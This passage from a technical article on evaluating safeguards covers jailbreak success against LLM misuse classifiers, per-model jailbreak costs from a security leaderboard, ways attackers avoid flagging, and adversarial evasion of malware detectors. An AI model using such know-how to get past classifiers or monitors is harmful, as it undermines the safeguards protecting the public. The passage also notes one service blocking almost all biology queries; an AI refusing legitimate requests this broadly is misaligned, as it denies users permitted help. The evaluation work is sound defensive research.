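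Losses persist in some kinds of work. Across all the models, the tax was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step biology task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. Real misuse may be more like a long project than a multiple-choice quiz, so the small losses on quizzes may overstate how much of the model's ability an attacker keeps.

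But the attacker gets to choose the jailbreak, and the average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to the best one. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the strongest jailbreak, which also got 92% to 100% of harmful biology exchanges past Anthropic's deployed classifier on three models. The classifier test used just 25 prompts, so even 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of 89%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't produce worse answers. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to reduce capability when they argue that a model is safe.

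A tester can account for answer quality by multiplying the share of requests that get through by the share of normal accuracy that remains. On 100 questions that a model normally answers correctly, an attack that gets through 90% of the time but reduces accuracy by 90% yields 9 correct answers, while one that gets through 50% of the time and reduces accuracy by 2% yields 49. The first attack would look almost twice as dangerous if the tester measured only success rate.

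### Six units for one budget

Once the tester has fixed the goal, they need a unit for measuring the attacker's effort, but none of the common units captures all of it.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed features or bytes | How far a file moves from the original | The work of finding the change, and whether the file still runs |
| Queries | How often the attacker contacts the system | The cost of each query and the work done between queries |
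| Flagged queries | How visible the attack is to the provider | Attempts that fail without a flag, and effort spent elsewhere |
| Computation | The machine work behind different attacks, on one scale | Human skill, and access to the model |
| Money | What the attacker has to pay, in a unit that everyone understands | Changing prices, free accounts and unpaid expert time |
| Expert hours | Human skill and persistence | Differences between experts, and how much software does for them |

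Queries are the easiest unit to count, and a provider can limit them. Flagged queries matter more if the provider bans accounts that collect too many flags. If every failed try sets off a flag and each try succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker collects (1 − *p*) / *p* flags on average before the first success, or 99 flags at *p* = 1%. An attacker who can practice on a copy of the classifier collects no flags until the final attempt, so counting flags is informative only when the threat model rules out such a copy.

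The number of hours an attack takes depends on the attacker's skill. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase, although testers eventually succeeded against every system. Such measurements track progress well if the testers are similarly skilled each time. They understate progress if later testers are more skilled and overstate it if later testers are less skilled.

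Reporting a test's attack budget in several units takes little effort and prevents misreadings. Anthropic reported 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts for one test of its classifiers, or about 116 attempts an hour. A reader who knew only the hours might imagine slow, careful manual work. The UK AI Security Institute found that one automated attack cost little money but required a very large number of queries, so the same safeguard could look weak when the budget is measured in money and strong when it is measured in queries.

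### From one try to many

The simplest model of a repeated attack assumes that each try has the same chance of success *p*, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries then has the same form as the earlier chance of at least one false positive in a conversation:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those rates describe each company's safeguards as a whole, including the model's own refusals. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would grow with the number of attempts as follows.

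| Tries | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 44% | 13% |
| 50 | 95% | 51% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 76% |

The ratio between the two models' success rates falls from about four at one try to 1.3 at a hundred. A difference that looks decisive at one try may hardly matter to an attacker who can make a hundred, so a success rate means little unless the number of tries is also given.

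The same assumption gives an expected cost. If each try costs *c*, the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, and the expected cost to the first success is

*c* / *p*

At an invented price of $0.50 per try, this comes to about $9 for the first model and $36 for the second. The cost varies a lot around this average. When *p* is small, an attacker who spends *c* / *p* has about a 63% chance of succeeding, and one who spends a tenth of that has nearly a 10% chance. If a thousand people might try, the developer should consider those who succeed for far less than the average cost, as well as the average itself.

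When all the tester's attempts fail, *p* is unknown, but the earlier calculation for a detector without false positives applies again. After *n* independent failures, *p* is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Dividing *c* by that upper limit gives a lower bound on the expected cost:

*c* / *p* ≥ *nc* / 3, approximately

The tester spent *nc*, so the bound is one third of the cost of the test. A tester who spends $600 without success can claim that this kind of attack costs at least $200 on average. To claim $1 million, the tester would have to spend $3 million on failed attempts. A low bound may therefore be the result of a small test rather than a weak safeguard.

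### When one try affects the next

Independence can fail because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% came from 5.7% of requests that always got through and 94.3% that never did. After a hundred tries at each request, the success rate would still be 5.7%, not the 99.7% the formula gives. Real requests presumably lie between this case and one where all requests are equally difficult. The formula with the average *p* will then usually overstate how many requests eventually succeed, so the tester should repeat the tries on each request and count how many get through.

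Tries may also be variations on one idea. If a thousand of them fail for the same reason, they provide little more evidence than a single failure, and the bound *nc* / 3 is much too high because *n* should count distinct attempts. Defenders break the assumption in the other direction if they patch a weakness during the attack, which makes later tries less likely to succeed.

The formula fails most seriously when an attacker learns from feedback. A padlock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, so guessing at random takes 1,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, an attacker can set one dial at a time and open the lock in at most 30 tries. After 300 failed random guesses, the formula gives a lower bound of 100 tries, which is correct for random guessing but more than three times too high for someone who hears the clicks.

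Calculating the chance of success over repeated tries can't replace a test with an adaptive attacker. However many times random search fails, those failures aren't evidence that an attacker who learns from earlier attempts would also fail. To draw a budget curve for a learning attacker, the tester has to let the attacker learn and then measure how its success rate changes as its effort accumulates.

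### Computation as the budget

Ehghaghi and colleagues object to counting tries because one step of an attack can take many times as much computation as one step of another, a difference that "100% success within ten steps" leaves out. They instead measure effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic operations. A language model with *N* parameters uses about 2*NL* of them to process *L* tokens. The total for an attack includes running the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges whether each answer is harmful.

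They run an attack for up to ten steps on each harmful request and stop at the first success. For each number of steps, they calculate two quantities:

1. The risk, which is the share of requests that have succeeded by that step.
2. The average computation used per request up to that step.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation per request. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at the first step where at least half of the requests have succeeded. If fewer than half have succeeded after ten steps, the researchers record the compute to 50% risk as infinite.

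They tested ten models with three published attacks on two collections of harmful requests, repeating each test ten times. The clearest result is for Tulu 3, an openly released 8-billion-parameter family. The table compares its base model, which has had no safety training, with the final version on a collection of 200 requests, and gives computation in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | Base: success within ten steps | Base: compute to 50% risk | Final: success within ten steps | Final: compute to 50% risk |
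|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100% | 9.2 | 90% | 25.7 |
| Middle | 100% | 11.2 | 79% | 72.4 |
| Most expensive | 100% | 59.3 | 54% | 503.6 |

The three attacks on the base model have the same success rate, but the most demanding one needs over six times as much computation as the least demanding. In the final version this ratio grows to about 20, because training multiplied the computation needed for the most demanding attack by more than eight and for the least demanding by less than three. An attacker who can choose will use the attack that needs the least computation, so the lowest computation figure matters most for security, and a defence that only makes the other attacks more demanding adds little.

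The curves can also cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a version given extra safety training. Under the middle attack, the ordinary model was more robust when the attacker used little computation, but by the tenth step 98% of requests had succeeded against it, compared with 75% against the safer version. Which of two models is better can therefore depend on the attacker's budget, just as it can depend on the false-positive rate.

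Computation is a poor measure of what an attacker pays to use a commercial service, because the customer pays the listed price however much computation the provider uses. Larger models also take more operations per token, so a large model can look more robust than a small one even if attacks on both succeed after the same number of tries. The measure therefore works better for comparing attacks on the same model than for comparing models of different sizes. The three attacks also weren't designed to defeat each model's defences, and a tailored attack could succeed with less computation than any of them.

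### Money as the budget

FAR.AI uses dollars to compare commercial models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe its June and July 2026 tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled jailbreaks from 67 components, which allow more than 100 million combinations, and chose 1,500 to test. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 based on what tends to work.

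The 360 harmful requests included 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers ran the tests in three rounds.

1. Try each variant on 8 requests per domain, and keep it for a domain if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, again requiring half.
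3. Try the remaining ones on all 72, and apply the 75% criterion for a universal jailbreak.

The table counts variants that were universal in at least one domain. The costs refer to random search.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Cost per jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
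| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |

The expert's variants worked about twelve times as often as randomly chosen ones on Grok 4.5 (77% versus 6.3%) and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (46% versus 1.8%). The expert used the same components and didn't tailor the variants to any model, so the difference comes from general experience. An attack budget estimated by assuming random search is therefore much too high for an attacker with that experience.

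The dollar figures also depend on what the researchers divide by what. The $58 is the total spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to a careful attacker who stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per request · requests per variant · variants tried per success · correction for near-duplicates

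This is a more detailed version of *c* / *p*. The attacker tries each variant on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Confirming a remaining variant takes 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker variant and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger. The last factor raises the cost if the successes are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has to find a single weakness instead of any of several.

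Under this definition, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges leave out biology, where the random search found nothing for either model. If the attacker skips the cheap first check, the ranges rise to $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, compared with $206 for the careful attacker. The two models rank in the same order on all of these figures, but none is an absolute price for a jailbreak, and all assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

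The announcement also describes the $58 as enough for an attack that works "across every domain we tested". This overstates the result, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in a single domain, and neither set of variants contained a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The lower bounds for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol follow from the same reasoning as *nc* / 3. The bound is $14,200 in every domain where random search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't be used to rank these results. It also applies only to an attacker who draws at random from the same collection. The calculation bounds average spending, so a lucky attacker could spend less, although Timm and colleagues write that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists.

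Mistakes in grading could hide some successes. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content. On 600 answers that humans also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a variant that truly worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and narrowly fail the criterion. These misses probably didn't affect the main comparison, because the human labellers found no successes in 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models. The graders also didn't check whether the content was correct, so the leaderboard doesn't measure the jailbreak tax.

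A bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive search because they considered it too expensive to run across so many variants and requests. They note, however, that it can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The expert's variants don't fill this gap, because they reflect only knowledge from before the test, whereas an adaptive attacker also uses feedback during it. We therefore can't use the $14,200 to estimate what an adaptive attacker would have to spend against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the strongest jailbreak came from an adaptive search and got past the classifiers on three earlier Claude models nearly every time.

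The leaderboard doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests either. The 2.3% false-positive rate in the report is the share of failed attacks that the graders wrongly counted as successes. The table of blocked requests covers only the 360 harmful ones, sent without any jailbreak. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of them before the model began to answer. A service that blocked every request would have matched that result and tied for first place on the leaderboard. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 a month earlier with almost all biology queries blocked, so at least in biology, its result may be due as much to that wide safety margin as to skill at recognising misuse.

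## Running the attack and reporting detection at each budget

One measurement can cover both the detection threshold and the attacker's budget. Let *D*(*α*, *b*) be the share of harmful inputs that a system still flags when its false-positive rate (FPR) is *α* and the attacker has budget *b*. *D*(*α*, 0) is the ordinary detection rate. Raising *b* at a fixed *α* gives the budget curve, and varying *α* at a fixed *b* gives an ROC curve under attack.

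An input counts as caught only if the attacker can't produce any version of it that gets through. Let *τ*(*α*) be the threshold that gives an FPR of *α*, and *A*(*x*, *b*) the set of versions of a harmful input *x* that the attacker can make within the budget and that still do harm. Then

*D*(*α*, *b*) = share of harmful inputs *x* for which *s*(*x′*) > *τ*(*α*) for every *x′* in *A*(*x*, *b*)

No tester can try every version of a file. If all the attempted attacks on a file fail, the tester counts it as caught, although a better attack might have worked. Apart from sampling error, the measured detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the true rate.

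The attacker's budget is the number of a file's features the attacker may change. The table gives the lowest score the attacker reaches at each budget for each of five invented malicious files.

| | No changes | 10 features | 50 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| File 2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| File 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| File 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
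| File 5 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Detection rate at a threshold of 0.8 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The bottom two rows show the same attacks at different thresholds. Changing 10 features has no effect on detection at a threshold of 0.5, but reduces detections by a quarter at 0.8. A budget curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the FPR.

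### The test in five steps

1. Freeze the detector and the threshold, and check the realised FPR on harmless test data.
2. Attack the whole defended system.
3. Start with a budget of zero and raise it step by step.
4. For each harmful input, keep the best attack found at that budget or any smaller one.
5. Report the detection rate at each step, with its uncertainty and the realised FPR.

The second step matters because most products consist of several parts. Suppose two detectors each catch 50% of the attacked files. Together they may catch anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how much their detections overlap, so the tester can't work out the combined rate from separate tests. Likewise, two detectors with an FPR of 0.1% each have a combined FPR between 0.1% and 0.2%.

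In Google's 2025 test of Gmail's malware pipeline, a production system, attacks that changed 13 bytes of a file succeeded 90% of the time. After Google added a defence, an attacker who could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Both the system and the budget changed, so the two results don't belong on one curve. The defence probably helped more than the drop suggests, since the second attacker could change almost four times as many bytes. A full report would give results for both versions at 13 and 50 bytes, along with the share of harmless attachments each version flags.

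The fourth step guards against testing with weak attacks. Doan and colleagues ran two attacks on the same hardened malware detector. They defined the budget as the largest change allowed to any one of a file's 2,381 features. The table gives the share of malware the detector still caught.

| Largest change per feature | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker attack | 95.28% | 94.87% | 95.24% | 93.78% | 92.20% |
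| Stronger attack | 94.97% | 92.19% | 69.96% | 35.20% | 30.79% |

A tester who tried only the weaker attack would report a detection rate of 92% at the largest budget, three times the rate under the stronger attack. The weaker attack's row also shows detection rising slightly between budgets of 0.05 and 0.1. This couldn't happen with the best possible attack, because an attacker who may change each feature by 0.1 may also change it by only 0.05. The rise means the weaker attack missed changes within its budget that would have evaded detection.

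Keeping the best attack for each input suits an attacker who needs one particular file or answer to get through. For a universal jailbreak, the tester should count how many requests each method gets through on its own. Suppose three methods each get 30% of harmful requests past a misuse classifier, and no request gets through with more than one of them. An attacker who can try all three gets 90% of the requests through, but the best single method gets only 30%. The tester should report both figures.

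For the uncertainty, the usual approximation is that a measured rate *D* from *n* independent inputs has a 95% margin of about

±1.96 · √(*D*(1 − *D*) / *n*)

At a detection rate of 60%, the margin of error is 3 percentage points with 1,000 files and 13 points with 54. The real margin is wider if many of the files belong to the same malware family. In that case, the tester should resample whole families, just as they would resample whole users when measuring false positives.

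When two detectors are tested on the same harmful inputs, it is better to compare them using the inputs on which they disagree. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacked files, detector A catches 90 that B misses, and B catches 50 that A misses. A's detection rate is then 4 percentage points higher. If both rates are around 60%, treating the two results as independent gives the difference a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so it might be due to chance. Using the disagreements gives a margin of about 2.3 points, which is small enough to conclude that A is better on files of this kind.

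### Twenty million files and six budgets

Doan and colleagues come closest to applying all three rules for testing malware detectors. Their detector combines two methods. They used the 20 million files in Sophos's SOREL-20M corpus and assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its weights and training data.

One is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples as well as from the examples as they are. In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise the average, over the training files, of

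max loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*), over all changes *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every feature *i*

where *f* is the network, *y* is the correct label and *ε* is the training budget, which was 0.03. For each file, the computer searches for the permitted change that makes the network most wrong, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets even that version right.

The other method is Bayesian. An ordinary network has a single set of weights, though many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty by using many sets of weights. In practice, the researchers trained five networks together on the Sophos data, with a training term that pushes their weights apart, and averaged the outputs. An altered file then has to lower the average to evade detection, and a weakness in one network may not exist in the others.

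They compared this detector with a single network that had also gone through adversarial training. The table shows how much of the attacked malware each one caught.

| Largest change per feature | Single network | Bayesian detector | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.38% | 95.52% | 0.1 |
| 0.03 | 93.31% | 94.20% | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.92% | 90.53% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 47.74% | 62.86% | 15.1 |
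| 0.2 | 17.34% | 25.42% | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 13.30% | 23.10% | 9.8 |

Testing only up to a budget of 0.05 would have shown almost no difference between the two detectors. At 0.1 the Bayesian detector is 15 points ahead, and at 0.2 both miss about three quarters of the malware or more. Testing at several budgets is needed to show where each detector fails.

The same budget can also mean different things on different data. With no attack, the Bayesian detector caught 89.2% of the malware in the EMBER2018 files, a lower share than in the Sophos files. At a budget of 0.3, it caught 52.6%, a higher share than in the Sophos files, while the single network caught 42.8%. The budget also has no obvious equivalent in bytes, money or hours, so a company can use the table to rank these two detectors but not to work out how much protection either would provide.

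Some of the advantage may come from having more networks. Doan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes an earlier version of the study. In it, Doan found that using ten networks instead of five raised detection at a budget of 0.1 from 62.9% to 70.0%. An older Bayesian method of adversarial training reached 56.7% at that budget, and at 0.3 it was hardly better than the single network. Nguyen and colleagues had already found that averaging five networks, without any Bayesian method, improved detection at a strict FPR. The fairest comparison for the Bayesian detector would be five networks adversarially trained separately.

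A more serious problem is that the budget figures probably weren't measured at a low FPR. The study's formal argument treats a file as malicious when its score is above 0.5, and the thesis defines robustness as accuracy on attacked samples. Neither gives an FPR for the budget table. The results at low FPRs come from tests without an attacker, and mostly from networks without adversarial training. At an FPR of 1%, the Bayesian version of those networks caught 97.95% of the Sophos malware and the ordinary version caught 97.74%. At lower FPRs, the Bayesian networks' lead grew to as much as 20 points.

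The study uses 20 million files and covers both low false-positive rates (FPRs) and attacks with rising budgets, but it apparently never tests an attack at a low FPR. If a threshold of 0.5 flags too many harmless files for use in a product, a stricter threshold would lower detection at every budget, as in the example with five files. The ranking of the detectors might also change, though the Bayesian networks' lead at low FPRs is some reason to expect that it wouldn't.

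Doan and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between a detector's error rates with and without an attack. That limit depends on how well the detector classifies the attacked examples, so the proof doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. It helps little at budgets of 0.1 and above, where measured detection falls steeply.

The thesis also suggests that the networks' uncertainty about their verdict could serve as a second alarm, because attacked files raised it at a budget of 0.1, where detection starts to collapse. Doan sees a dilemma for the attacker, since small changes fail to evade the detector and large ones reveal the attack. That is plausible, but an attacker who knows about the second alarm would try to keep the uncertainty low too. The second alarm would also flag some unusual harmless files. A proper test would count those towards the same FPR and let the attacker try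 to evade both alarms at once.

### From altered features to altered files

The budget table concerns lists of features, not working programs. Doan and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because a detector that is robust to changes in the features must also be robust to altered files. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Every altered file has a list of features, and the detector judges the file by that list alone.
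2. The limits on changes to real files, which must keep working, are at least as strict as the limits on changes to the features.
3. So if some real file evades the detector, some list within the feature limits evades it too.
4. So if no list within the feature limits evades the detector, no real file does.

The logic is valid, but it depends on the second point. As with the earlier cap of 50 changed features, a simple edit to a real file can exceed the limits. If the edit moves even one feature by 0.5, the test did not cover the resulting feature list. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that an attacker can modify almost any feature that static analysis collects, and argues that developers should address attacks when they design the features. It also proves that every robust detector amounts to a monotonic detector on some underlying set of features, meaning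 one whose score never falls when those features increase.

The detectors also fell short of the fourth point. Even at the training budget of 0.03, the Bayesian detector missed 5.8% of the attacked malware. For the files it caught, the search found no list that evaded the detector, but one may exist.

Doan and colleagues therefore also tested real altered files. One set contained 7,137 viruses, each made 100,000 bytes longer by a method that won the Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition in 2019. The other contained 1,001 altered malicious files released by other researchers. The table shows the share of files caught.

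| Detector | Lengthened files | Released files |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 92.5% | 11.2% |
| Single network | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Bayesian networks | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Single network, adversarial training | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Bayesian networks, adversarial training | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Adversarial training on features clearly helped against these files. The decision trees did well against one set and failed almost completely against the other, which shows how much the results depend on the attack.

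The 99.9% detection rate is less impressive than it looks. It comes without an FPR, and a detector that flagged every file would score 100%. It is also higher than the 95.5% that the same kind of detector caught in the Sophos data without any attack, so these sets must contain easier malware, or the alterations must look suspicious. Most importantly, nobody made the files to evade this detector, so they test whether it resists attacks developed against other detectors. An attacker who could query it might do much better.

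*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) later put the claim to a harder test, using a detector that converts Windows programs into images and is updated every month with 500 newly labelled files. The researchers attacked it in two ways. The feature attack could change every pixel by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. The file attack had to produce a working program at most 5% larger than the original, and could try up to 240 versions of each file. The researchers then hardened the detector against each attack separately and tested each hardened version against both.

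| Adversarial training | Success of the feature attack | Success of the file attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| Against the feature attack | as low as 3.2% | no consistent improvement |
| Against the file attack | 100% | 3% to 5% |

Training on altered features, as Doan and colleagues recommend, did not reliably protect against altered files. At FPRs of 1% and 2%, most detectors trained this way did no better against the file attack than the undefended detector, and some did worse.

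These results show the proof's second point failing in practice, though they don't refute the proof. The training assumed small changes to every pixel, but the file attack made changes in a few places that were larger than the training allowed for. A misuse classifier has a similar gap between a text and the numbers that represent it inside the model. A classifier that resists small changes to those numbers may not resist rewording, because rewording a request can change the numbers a lot while keeping the meaning the same. The tester therefore has to attack with real files or real text.

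### Attacks at a fixed false-positive rate

Li and colleagues set thresholds for each detector at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The choice of threshold had a large effect on the weaker feature attack's average success rate against one lightly hardened version.

| FPR | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 40% |

Cutting the FPR by three quarters more than doubled the attacker's success. The true effect may be larger, because the bottom row includes only files that every detector flagged even at its strictest threshold, and these were presumably the easiest to recognise. At an FPR of 0.01%, which is closer to what an antivirus product needs, the attack might succeed nearly every time, but the study had far too few harmless files (16,000, used partly for training) to test this.

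The hardened detectors also failed above their training budget, much as they did in the Sophos data. The best defence trained for changes of 2 steps let the 8-step attack succeed 70% of the time at an FPR of 2%. When the same defence was trained for 8 steps, that attack succeeded 9% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness was local, meaning that a detector learns to resist changes up to a certain size and little beyond it. A tester should therefore find out which budget the developer trained against and test well past it, because a curve that ends there shows the detector at its best.

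The file attack's 13% success rate against the undefended detector was surprisingly low, and could have meant that the attack wasn't working properly. Li and colleagues checked by running it on another published detector at an FPR of 1%, where it succeeded over 90% of the time, in line with earlier results. When an attack fails in any test of a safeguard, the tester should show that the same attack, run by the same people, succeeds against another target.

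*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious Python packages, which attackers upload to the public repository PyPI, hoping programmers will install them. The researchers altered the packages' source code without changing what it did. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best detector gave these results on a benchmark of about 6,500 packages.

| Detector | Detection, unaltered | Detection, attacked |
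|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| Adversarial training | 95.64% | 86.81% |

The researchers reran the attack against the hardened detector, so the bottom row covers new packages rather than the ones that had fooled the original. Reusing the old packages would have measured resistance to an attacker who doesn't notice that the target has changed. The new attack still used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so the 86.81% result may not hold against an attacker who invents a different kind.

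They then ran both detectors on 122,398 package releases that PyPI received over 80 days. The large difference between the detectors almost disappeared. At the same FPR, the ordinary detector caught 242 of 354 malicious releases (68%) and the hardened one caught 246 (69%). Real attackers were not yet making much use of the alterations that hardening helped against. Only 66 of the 254 malicious releases that at least one detector caught contained any of them.

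The attack test is still useful, because attackers would have more reason to use the alterations once detectors blocked everything else. But *D*(*α*, *b*) is a forecast of detection if attackers use a budget of *b*, not the share of current malware that a detector will catch. The 26-point drop from 95% on the benchmark to 69% on live data occurred without the researchers' attack, which lowered the hardened detector's detection rate by a further 9 points.

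In a second period of 37 days, fresh training data improved detection more than hardening did. Adding the labelled packages from the first period raised the number of malicious releases caught, out of 216, from 147 to 167 for the ordinary detector and from 153 to 180 for the hardened one. Until attackers begin to adapt, a team with limited time may do better to collect recent examples than to harden its detector.

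Montaruli and colleagues also chose an operating point for PyPI's administrators, who have little time for false alarms. At a target FPR of 0.1%, the final detector produced about 2.2 false positives a day and found about 2.5 malicious releases a day. It caught roughly 92 of the 216 malicious releases, or 43%, compared with 83% at an FPR of 1%. The attack test used only the 1% threshold, so the detection rate under attack at 0.1% is unknown. It also used a single attack budget, so it doesn't show how detection changes as the budget grows. Together, these studies cover strict thresholds, rising budgets and millions of files, but no single study covers all three.

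### Setting the threshold again after hardening

Adversarial training changes a detector's scores. The network trains on malicious files altered to resemble harmless ones, and as it learns to flag them, it may also give higher scores to some harmless files that look similar. If the tester keeps the old threshold, the detector may catch more altered malware simply because it flags more of everything.

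| Detector | Threshold | FPR | Detection at 50 changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.1% | 40% |
| Hardened, old threshold | 0.80 | 0.5% | 70% |
| Hardened, new threshold | 0.93 | 0.1% | 50% |

With the old threshold, hardening appears to add 30 points. At the original FPR it adds only 10, and the other 20 come from accepting five times as many false alarms. Lowering the original detector's threshold could have achieved some of that improvement without any new training. Hardening can also lower scores, in which case the old threshold makes the new detector look worse than it is.

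Doan and colleagues report 99.9% for real altered files. But if the hardened and ordinary networks all used a threshold of 0.5, their FPRs may have differed, and part of the hardened networks' gain may be due to extra false alarms. Publishing each detector's realised FPR would settle this.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a new threshold for every detector, using the same harmless files each time. But when they updated the detector with fewer than 500 newly labelled files, scores shifted so far that the threshold for a low FPR moved close to 1 and the detector became unusable.

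Testing at a fixed FPR shows how much detection is lost to hardening, a loss that could easily stay hidden if false positives varied. Montaruli and colleagues trained ten versions of their detector with different numbers of attacked packages. Every version produced between 1,210 and 1,220 false positives on the live data, so the detection rates are directly comparable. The version trained with a fifth of the attacked packages caught 69% of the malicious releases, and the version trained with all of them caught 41%.

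The near-constant number of false positives suggests that the researchers set the thresholds using the live data, a shortcut that Nguyen and colleagues criticised. This shortcut matters less when comparing versions. The researchers also used the same data to choose the best amount of attacked material, so the second period of 37 days is the fairer test of the final choice.

After moving the threshold, the tester usually has to run the attack again. Some attacks, including Li and colleagues' file attack, stop as soon as the score drops below the threshold, because the attacker has then succeeded. If the threshold is 0.93, such an attack may stop at 0.92, and the tester won't know whether it could have reached 0.79. An attack that always pushes the score as low as it can needs only one run, and the tester can then calculate the detection rate for any threshold, as with the five invented files.

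### Counting every harmful input

Many studies report attack success only for inputs that the detector caught before the attack. This is sensible because the attack isn't responsible for inputs the detector had already missed. But the figure leaves out those misses, so a detector that misses many inputs can look robust.

If an attack succeeds on a share *r* of the inputs that the detector first caught, then

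*D*(*α*, *b*) = *D*(*α*, 0) · (1 − *r*)

Inputs that the detector misses without an attack stay missed, because the attacker can simply submit them unchanged.

| Detector | Detection without attack | Attack success on detected files | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 63% |

B catches more malware than A both with and without an attack, so nobody who cares about the malware that gets through would choose A, even though A looks three times as robust when judged by attack success.

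Li and colleagues hardened the detector against the file attack in two ways. They trained one version on attacked copies of only the newest files, and a second on attacked copies of the older files as well. The attack succeeded 5.1% of the time against the first version and 3.2% against the second, but the second caught 32 to 44 percentage points less unaltered malware than the undefended detector, while the first lost at most 4 points. The second also took 18.4 hours to prepare for each monthly update, compared with about 45 minutes for the first.

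Suppose the undefended detector catches 80% of unaltered malware. The attack succeeds 13% of the time, so the detector would still catch about 70% under attack. The hardened version with the lowest attack success rate would catch at most 48% before the attack and 46% after it. On these assumptions, the undefended detector would catch over 20 percentage points more under attack than that version. The other hardened version would catch at least 72% under attack, slightly more than the undefended detector.

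The calculation is rough because the success rates come from a selected set of files. The nine detectors in the study caught different malware, so the researchers attacked only the files that all nine had caught, to give each detector the same test. This makes the success rates comparable, but it limits the test to the most recognisable malware, which even the weakest detector caught. For one month at an FPR of 0.5%, only 54 of more than 1,300 files remained. The attack may well succeed more than 13% of the time on the harder files that only the undefended detector caught, but it would need to succeed about 42% of the time overall to bring that detector down to the level of the version with the lowest attack success.

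Calculating the detection rate over all harmful inputs tests every detector on the same set without discarding any files. An input that the detector misses before any alteration counts as missed at every budget. Li and colleagues also published the detection rates on unaltered malware, so readers can at least see the trade-off. A test of a misuse classifier that counts only jailbreaks of requests the classifier would otherwise have blocked should likewise report the detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. If the classifier lets 40% of those through, attackers don't need a jailbreak for them.

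## Comparing AI safeguards at the same false-positive rate

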